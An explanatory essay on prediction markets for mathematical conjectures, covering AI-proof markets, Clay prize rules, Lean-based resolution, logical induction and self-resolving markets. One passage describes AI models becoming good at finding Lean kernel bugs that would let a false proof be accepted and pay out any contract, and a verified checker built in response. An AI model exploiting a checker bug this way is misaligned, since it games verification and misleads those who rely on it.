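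These markets were very thin. By December 2025 only 19 people had traded on the 129 conjectures, and the prices of related contracts were inconsistent. In July 2025 the contract on AI solving a Millennium problem before 2030 stood at 31%, while Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, which has nearly the same rules, gave 55% to the years 2025 to 2029. A trader could have bought Yes on the first and bet against those years on the second, paying about 76 units of play money for a near-certain 100. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* allowed two more years but stood at only 35%. A real-money Polymarket contract on a solution in 2025 attracted only 228 traders and about $50,000, according to the data site Struct.

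I wouldn't conclude much about calibration from this record. The prices for the nearer deadlines were too low in hindsight, but they all depended on how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, so they are little more than one test. Prices of 31% to 42% for the longer deadlines look reasonable for a surprise of this size.

### Rules that delay or block payment

The prize contracts were more clearly mispriced, as traders could have found by reading the prize rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. A prize before 2028 therefore required a solution published by the end of 2025, and there was none. Kalshi's Yes contract on a prize before 2028 should have been almost worthless in 2026, but it cost 16 cents in April and 13 cents in June.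 In April, the No contract cost 86 cents, so a buyer stood to earn 16% in about 20 months unless the institute changed its rules.

The Riemann proof could earn a prize before 2030 only if a qualifying outlet publishes it by the end of 2027 and the institute then decides quickly. That looks doubtful because the proof's written explanation exceeds 250,000 pages. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute called the proof a moment of "enormous historic significance", but said that human understanding was still required and that the institute's unhurried evaluation remained valuable.

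Kalshi's terms may also exclude a prize for Navier–Stokes, because they require "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof". The official problem can be solved by proving either that smooth solutions always exist or that they can break down, and OpenAI proved the latter. If the institute awards that prize, traders could dispute whether the solution counts as a positive proof.

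Other contracts have similar defects. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* set a deadline of 2025 but relied on the Clay Institute to judge the proof, which it could not have done before 2027. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* requires publication in a prestigious journal. "No proof" was priced at 86% in October 2025, but the rules cancel the market if there is no proof. If cancellation means refunds, buyers of "No proof" can lose their money but can never win, so the option should be worth nothing. The other prices should then be read as probabilities conditional on a proof appearing.

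The Riemann proof also moved the price of a contract on P versus NP, which asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz reports that Kalshi's price for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. The contract covers a resolution in either direction, so its price reflects only the expected timing. Traders had learned a great deal about how fast AI could find proofs, though nothing direct about P versus NP. Mowshowitz thought the old price was too low, but also objected to a 16% chance of a verified answer in the 37 days left in 2026.

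### Letting a proof checker decide

Journals and prize committees are slow because people have to read the proof. Lean is a programming language in which an author can write every step of a proof for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps.

A contract could name a formal statement, a version of Lean, the axioms a proof may use and a deadline. It would pay buyers if someone submitted a proof that passed the checks by the deadline, and otherwise the sellers would win. Nobody would have to judge whether mathematicians had accepted the proof.

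The Riemann proof shows how quickly this could work. It contains 17 million lines of Lean code. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, whose results appear in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), ran several checkers on the day of the announcement. One took about 28 minutes and another a little over three. The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's users certified the proof. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. They applied four tests from the blog post Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which could serve almost unchanged as a contract's resolution rules:

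- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the conjecture.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one.
- Independent checkers accept the proof.

The formal statement is the easiest place to make an expensive mistake. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements, records several. Its version of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns geometric shapes defined by equations, covered only shapes with no points, so it was easy to prove. Its version of P versus NP mistakenly put every problem in NP. A statement that at least one of the official Navier–Stokes alternatives holds had a short proof that used no fluid dynamics. If a contract on such a statement traded at 5 cents with b = 100, a trader who noticed the flaw could make 300 dollars without solving the problem. An exchange can reduce this risk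 by using statements that experts have examined for years, as they had for the Riemann hypothesis, and by promising refunds if someone finds a flaw.

Lean code can also be correct but prove a different theorem from the intended one. According to a passage from the Xena post quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that the code did. In one case, the paper proved a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code was one of the paper's corollaries. Sutherland ruled out such a mismatch for the Riemann proof by using a program to compare the proved theorem with a separate file containing only the statement.

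The kernel can have bugs. If one lets it accept a false statement, a trader could use that to prove anything and collect on any contract. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in discoveries of such bugs in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked to. He responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof. This is the checker that took three minutes on the Riemann proof. A contract could require agreement from several independent checkers and a delay of a few weeks before payment, in case someone finds a bug.

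### Paying for separate steps of a proof

A market can pay people who make progress on a proof, whereas a prize goes to whoever completes it. Suppose a sponsor subsidizes a "proved by T" contract that starts at 5%, with b set so that the sponsor can lose at most 1 million dollars. A trader whose discovery justifies a price of 50% can buy until the price reaches that level, earning about 769,000 dollars if a proof appears by T. Whoever finishes the proof can earn the other 231,000. If no proof appears in time, the first trader loses about 214,000 dollars, which is a large risk for someone who has proved part of the result but doesn't know whether anyone can supply the rest.

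A proposal called logical share splitting would let such traders profit from their own part with less risk. A share in a statement pays 1 dollar to anyone who can prove it, and shares in a false statement are free. If a trader gives the exchange a proof that two statements are equivalent, the trader can swap shares in one for shares in the other. The proposal's main rule is that a trader may also swap

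one share in A and one in B for one share in "A and B" and one in "A or B".

The swap never changes the total payment. Either pair pays 2 dollars if both statements are true, 1 dollar if exactly one is true, and nothing if both are false.

A real example shows how such contracts could divide the work of a proof. Artin's conjecture on primitive roots implies, for example, that there are infinitely many primes p for which the decimal expansion of 1/p repeats only after p − 1 digits. In 1967, Christopher Hooley proved that the conjecture follows from an extended form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge expects his method to extend to. Let A be the extended hypothesis and B be Artin's conjecture, and suppose a share in B costs 60 cents. Mona has a proof of A, and Nils has written Hooley's proof that A implies B in Lean.

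1. Mona shows the exchange her proof. This makes "not A" equivalent to a false statement, so she gets shares in it for free. She sells one to Nils for 20 cents.
2. Nils buys a share in B for 60 cents.
3. He swaps his two shares for one in "B and not A" and one in "B or not A".
4. "B or not A" means the same as "A implies B", which Hooley's argument proves. Nils submits the proof and collects 1 dollar.

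Nils has spent 80 cents and makes a profit of 20 cents, and Mona also makes 20 cents. Together they earn the 40-cent difference between the price of B and 1 dollar. Neither has to see the other's proof, and Nils gets his dollar even if A is false.

The exchange sees both proofs, but the sponsor may not. Mona can keep selling shares only while other people lack her proof, so she has a reason to keep it secret. The sponsor may therefore learn that Artin's conjecture is true without learning why. The exchange could publish every proof after a delay of, say, ten years.

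It is also hard to subsidize a search for either a proof or a disproof. If the sponsor sells one share in A and one in "not A" for a total of 99 cents, a trader can buy both and swap them for shares in "A and not A" and "A or not A". The first is worthless, but the second is a law of ordinary logic and pays 1 dollar immediately, so the trader makes a cent without proving anything about A.

A later version of the proposal removes that law by using intuitionistic logic, in which proving "A or not A" requires a proof of one of the two. However, Alpöge's proof relies on a Lean axiom that implies the law, so it could not redeem a share under those rules. The sponsor could instead subsidize shares in "A has a proof" and "not A has a proof". An ordinary proof is enough to redeem either share, and a trader can't cancel the two against each other because both claims may be false.

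## Claims with no date by which the answer is known

A contract on "proved by 2030" has a resolution date, but its price may reflect little more than how soon traders expect mathematicians to find a proof. A market that prices the truth of a claim directly has to do without the deadline. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh studied how far such a market is possible, starting with claims for which only one answer, true or false, could ever be confirmed.

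### When only one side can win

Suppose Olga and Paul bet on whether a certain program will ever halt. "It will halt" is a verifiable claim. If it is true, anyone who keeps the program running will eventually see it halt, but if it is false, nobody will ever see that it is false. Olga can spend 40 cents on an ordinary contract that pays 1 dollar when the program halts.

Paul's claim, "it will never halt", is falsifiable, but no observation can ever show that it is true, so an exchange that waits for the result will never pay him. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose paying him at the start. Paul buys his contract for 60 cents and immediately receives 1 dollar, so he gains Olga's 40 cents, but he must return the dollar if the program halts. If he thinks the chance of halting is p, he expects to make 0.40 − p dollars, just like the seller of a dated contract.

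Because of interest, the contracts' prices can differ from the probabilities of the claims. Suppose everyone knows that the program will halt in exactly 20 years, and banks pay 4% a year. A dollar in 20 years is worth 1/1.04²⁰ = 0.456 dollars today, so Olga's contract costs 46 cents even though her claim is certain. Paul's costs 54 cents even though his claim is certainly false, because he can keep 20 years of interest on the dollar. The prices would be almost the same for a program with a 46% chance of halting tomorrow and no chance of halting later.

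The exchange can correct the prices by adding interest to the debt. If the program halts after 20 years, Olga then receives 1.04²⁰ = 2.19 dollars, Paul owes the same amount, and each price equals the probability of the claim. But the exchange has to trust Paul to pay a debt that keeps growing. If it holds his dollar and the interest as security, he can never spend any of it, even if he is right. He can sell his contract when its price rises, but the buyer will have the same problem. The exchange could safely hold only the dollar and pay him the interest every year, but the prices would again depend on how soon the program might halt as well as how likely it is to halt.

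### Claims that waiting cannot settle

Some claims are neither verifiable nor falsifiable. For example, the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes means that for every number x, there is a twin-prime pair above x. Finding more pairs can't verify this, and a long stretch without any can't refute it. A proof could settle the question, but only if one exists and somebody finds it.

Logicians sort claims by how the quantifiers "there is" and "for all" alternate at the beginning. A verifiable claim needs one "there is", as in "there is a step at which the program halts". A falsifiable claim needs one "for all". The twin-prime claim has two alternating quantifiers, and so does its opposite, that there is an x such that, for all y above x, y and y + 2 are not both prime. Claims about long-run averages have three. "The average result of this experiment settles at 5" means that for every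 margin of error, there is a number of trials such that, for all larger numbers of trials, the average is within that margin of 5.

An exchange might try to value such contracts by checking larger and larger ranges of numbers. On day t it would look only at numbers up to t, and the contract would be worth 1 dollar if the claim held among them and nothing if it didn't. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show how this fails with the claim

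there is an x such that, for all y, x ≥ y.

This claim means that there is a largest number, which is false. But on day 10, x = 10 is at least as large as every y up to 10, so the contract is worth 1 dollar. The same is true on any day n with x = n, so the contract is always worth 1 dollar.

The exchange could try to fix this by finding, each day, the smallest x that has passed every check so far. If that number has changed since the day before, the contract is worth nothing that day. The contract on the claim that there is a largest number is then always worthless, as it should be. If a claim of this form is true, the exchange eventually reaches the smallest correct x and keeps it, so the contract stays at 1 dollar. But a contract on the claim that twin primes run out would be worth 1 dollar throughout each gap between pairs and drop to zero whenever a new pair appeared. If the pairs never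 run out, its value never settles.

### Why no formula works

A different formula would not help. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that no program can compute, for every claim and every day t, a contract value that tends to 1 dollar as t grows if the claim is true and to zero if it is false. Their result applies when the claims include all those with four alternating quantifiers. The statement "the value tends to 1" has only three alternating quantifiers, so such a program would turn every four-quantifier claim into an equivalent three-quantifier claim, which is impossible.

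Two quantifiers are already too many, as we can see by rounding the value. Let the program guess "true" on days when the value is above 50 cents and "false" on other days. The guesses may be wrong for a million years, but they eventually settle on the right answer. A claim is then true exactly when

there is a day T such that, for all t ≥ T, the guess on day t is "true",

and also exactly when

for all T, there is a day t ≥ T on which the guess is "true".

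We can therefore write every claim the program handles with its quantifiers in either order. This is part of the limit lemma, which the logician Joseph Shoenfield published in 1959. The program can't handle all two-quantifier claims, because some can be written in only one order.

A direct argument leads to the same conclusion. A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code, so a second program can calculate each day's guess about the claim "this program prints only finitely many lines" and print a line whenever the guess is "true". The claim has two quantifiers: there is a step such that, for all later steps, the program prints nothing. Whichever answer the guesses settle on is wrong: if they settle on "true", the program keeps printing and the claim is false, and if they settle on "false", it stops printing and the claim is true.

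Scoring rules fail for the same reason. Under the logarithmic rule, the payment for a report of 90% would have to tend to −0.105 if the claim is true and −2.303 if it is false. Guessing each day that the claim is true if the payment is above −1, and false otherwise, would again give guesses that are eventually always correct.

The result rules out a single method that works for all such claims. For any one claim, either "always 1 dollar" or "always nothing" is a correct formula, but the exchange may have no way to find out which.

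### Playing for the claim

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh adapt a game that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka used to explain what quantifiers mean, so that an exchange can settle a contract without waiting for a result. For a claim of the form "there is an x such that, for all y, some condition holds", the holder of the contract names x, and the opponent, having seen it, names y. Anyone can then check whether the condition holds for those two numbers, and the winner gets 1 dollar. Claims with more quantifiers take more moves.

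Because Paul moves after Olga, the problem with the largest number goes away. If Olga names 1,000, Paul answers 1,001 and wins. In the adapted game, a player can also name several numbers at once, which helps if they know that one of two candidates works but not which one.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh imagine a market of programs that trade these contracts and play the games with their own money. They prove that the price of every claim converges. Their main theorem is that the price tends to 1 dollar if some program can always win as the holder, and to zero if some program can always win as the opponent. If the price of a winning position stayed below 90 cents, a program could keep buying at that price and collecting a dollar.

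The theorem can't be right for all two-quantifier claims. If there is a suitable x, a program that names it always wins. If there isn't, an opponent can answer any x by trying y = 1, 2, 3, ... until one refutes it. One side therefore always has a winning program, so the theorem implies that the prices tend to the truth for every claim of this form. But a program can calculate the prices, and no program can produce values that tend to the truth for every such claim.

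The game has no time limit, and players may pass while they are still calculating. If Olga has named a correct x, Paul can therefore pass forever, and she never gets her dollar. The exchange can't tell whether he is close to a refutation or looking for one that doesn't exist. A time limit would guarantee payment, but the price would then depend on whether the players could find winning moves in time.

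Some true claims have no winning program even if everyone moves promptly. One obviously true example is "for every program x, there is a number y such that x either halts within y steps or never halts". To win, Olga needs a method that finds a large enough y for any program Paul names. She could then tell whether any program ever halts by running it for y steps, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. Paul has no winning program either. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave open where the prices of such claims settle. They connect their approach with constructivism, the view that a mathematical claim is true only if someone can give a method for establishing it.

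They also worry that in practice the price would partly reflect the cost of playing, since naming a candidate may take a second and refuting it a year of computer time. They suggest a separate market in playing programs, which would show that cost. It might also make an automated market maker possible by supplying moves, since the LMSR can only set prices.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) drops the requirement that prices reach 1 dollar for every true claim. Its market is an algorithm that simulates the traders and sets a price each day for every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. Meanwhile, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. The prices are meant to predict which statements it will prove.

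Each trader is a program that takes all the prices so far as input and returns orders to buy and sell. Its running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

The algorithm values a trader's holdings in many possible worlds, because the market would be pricing provability if contracts were worth something only when the prover proved their statements. A world labels every statement true or false, and it remains possible as long as it is consistent with everything the prover has proved and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". In an example from *Logical Induction*, a trader spends 5 dollars on ten contracts on A at 20 cents and ten on B at 30 cents. The prover then shows that A or B is true. In every world that remains, the contracts are worth at least 10 dollars, so the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead, even if the prover never proves A or B separately.

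A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds still possible at the time, has a lower limit but no upper limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one contract every day. It would risk 50 cents a day until the proof appeared, then make a guaranteed 50 cents a day. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

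Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can run such a market. It combines all possible traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day and limiting how much each can lose. It then looks for prices at which the large trader can make almost no money in any world. A reader's comment on Yuan's short introduction, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), explains why such prices exist. Each trader's orders must change smoothly with prices, so between a price at which the large trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. Such a price exists even for the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable, but with smooth orders the price of such statements tends to 50 cents.

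The other main theorems follow from the ban on exploitation:

- The price of every statement settles. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- The final prices form a consistent set of probabilities. They are 1 for statements the axioms prove, 0 for statements they refute, and strictly in between for statements they leave undecided.
- If a fast program produces an endless list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1 dollar, even if the proofs take far longer to find.
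- If no fast program can predict the digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is 7" on day n tends to 10 cents.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, also states a theorem about programs that never halt. If a fast program lists them, the market's price for "the nth program halts within this many steps" approaches zero as n grows, for any number of steps that a program can calculate from n, however large. The price of "this program will halt someday" may still be positive if the axioms can't rule that out.

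None of this conflicts with the impossibility result, because the prices of undecided statements don't reach 0 or 1 dollar. But this means the price of a true "for all" claim may never reach 1 dollar, even if the claim passes every check. This is hard to avoid. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Sawin and Demski that no program can approach beliefs that become certain of every true "for all" claim, avoid certainty without proof, and meet even a weak standard of consistency.

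Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They don't specify a running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm considers traders and possible prices. They also proved that no program can calculate how long the price of a provable statement will take to come within a given margin of a dollar, such as 1 cent. If a program could do this for every margin, we could search for a proof while checking smaller and smaller margins for one where the price was still too low after the calculated time. One of the two searches would always succeed, so we could tell whether any statement is provable, which is impossible. So someone who sees a price of 60 cents can't tell how much it will still move.

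Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also argue that logical induction ignores the structure of quantifiers, so it doesn't relate the price of "there is an x with property P" to the prices of "1 has property P", "2 has property P" and so on, as probability theory would. This is only partly true. With the usual axioms of logic, the final price of the "there is" claim can't be lower than that of any single case, but it can exceed the limit, as n grows, of the final prices of "at least one of the first n numbers has property P". Probability theory would not allow this, though Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh concede that their own final prices can't obey that rule for all claims either.

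They also object that a logical inductor takes its axioms for granted, when it should be able to conclude that a mathematical theory deserves trust because traders who use it make money. Logical induction can handle a new axiom, since its prices conditional on that axiom also form a logical inductor, but it gives no reason to trust the original axioms. This seems to me their strongest objection.

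Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's last objection is that logical induction doesn't extend easily beyond mathematics. A logical inductor can learn from observations if we add symbols for them that don't appear in the axioms, and in the limit it predicts sequences of such observations well. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge this, but reply that the method still doesn't use quantifiers.

In the discussion below Yuan's article, David Corfield, who had earlier written about betting on the Riemann hypothesis, asked about the analogies that lead mathematicians to believe a conjecture. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen replied that if a fast program could turn such analogies into accurate predictions, it could trade on them, so the prices would have to become at least as accurate. This argument concerns the distant future, so it doesn't help a sponsor who wants to pay a mathematician for an opinion today.

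### When a later report replaces the outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a way to pay traders without ever learning the answer. It could cover questions with no formal statement, such as whether a past tax cut raised employment. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports, and give their own probability. After each report, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. The sponsor pays the last few traders a flat fee and pays everyone else using the final report in place of the outcome.

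The payments follow the LMSR, but each contract pays the final probability in dollars instead of 1 dollar or nothing. In the earlier LMSR example, Carla paid 91.6 dollars for 138.6 contracts. If the final report were 90%, each contract would pay 90 cents and she would make a profit of 33.1 dollars.

Traders therefore do best by predicting the final report. If the last trader believes everyone's report and adds new information, an honest trader expects the final report to equal their own belief on average. However, traders might also try to influence the final report. If only one person reports after them, they can earn more by exaggerating, because this makes that person more certain, and a more extreme final report increases the payment.

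Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears when enough people with independent information report in between. Suppose each trader runs a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. By their formula, six later reports are enough to make honesty better than any other choice, so the last six traders get only the flat fee. If the sponsor wants an average of about 50 traders besides those six, the market should have a 1/56 chance of closing after each report. Each trader then has about a 10% chance of receiving only the flat fee.

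The proof has five assumptions:

- Traders are perfectly rational and care only about expected money, and everyone knows this.
- They share a common prior, which covers both the answer and everyone's private information, and everyone knows this too.
- Different pieces of private information always lead to different beliefs.
- The traders' information is independent given the true answer.
- Nobody's information is extremely weak or extremely strong.

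The fourth condition is the one under which immediate honesty is an equilibrium in an ordinary LMSR market. The first rules out logical uncertainty, so the theorem doesn't cover people who are unsure of a mathematical claim because they haven't done the calculation.

Honesty is also only one possible equilibrium. If everyone repeats the starting forecast, nobody gains by doing otherwise, and the traders earn only the flat fees. The traders could instead all swap Yes and No in their reports. If the market starts at 50%, this pays them as much as honesty does, but the sponsor gets the opposite of what the traders believe. Srinivasan and colleagues consider these equilibria less plausible.

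The assumption that traders share a common prior is the hardest to defend. Brown and McCormick imagine two groups of traders with different prior views of how the world works. If the last trader belongs to one group and ignores the other's reports, members of the other group lose money by reporting honestly. Suppose Quinn thinks there is a 20% chance that the tax cut raised employment. Whatever Quinn reports, nine in ten possible last traders will report 80% and the rest 20%, so the average final report is 74%. With b = 100 and a starting forecast of 50%, Quinn expects to lose 55.6 dollars by reporting 20% and to make 12.0 dollars by reporting 74%. If the contracts paid on the true answer instead of the last report, Quinn would expect to make 19.3 dollars by reporting 20%, whatever the others believed.

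Brown and McCormick conclude that the mechanism isn't truthful in general when priors differ, though it may work when the differences are small. They also worry about anonymous markets, where one person could make several of the last trades under different names. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that a sponsor with enough trusted experts could have them report last, but the other traders would then be predicting what those experts will say.

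Srinivasan and colleagues have not yet tested their design on real traders. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market that correctly predicted whether scientific findings would replicate in 75% of cases. The replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the actual results, so their accuracy isn't evidence that people forecast well when they know their payment will depend only on a later opinion.
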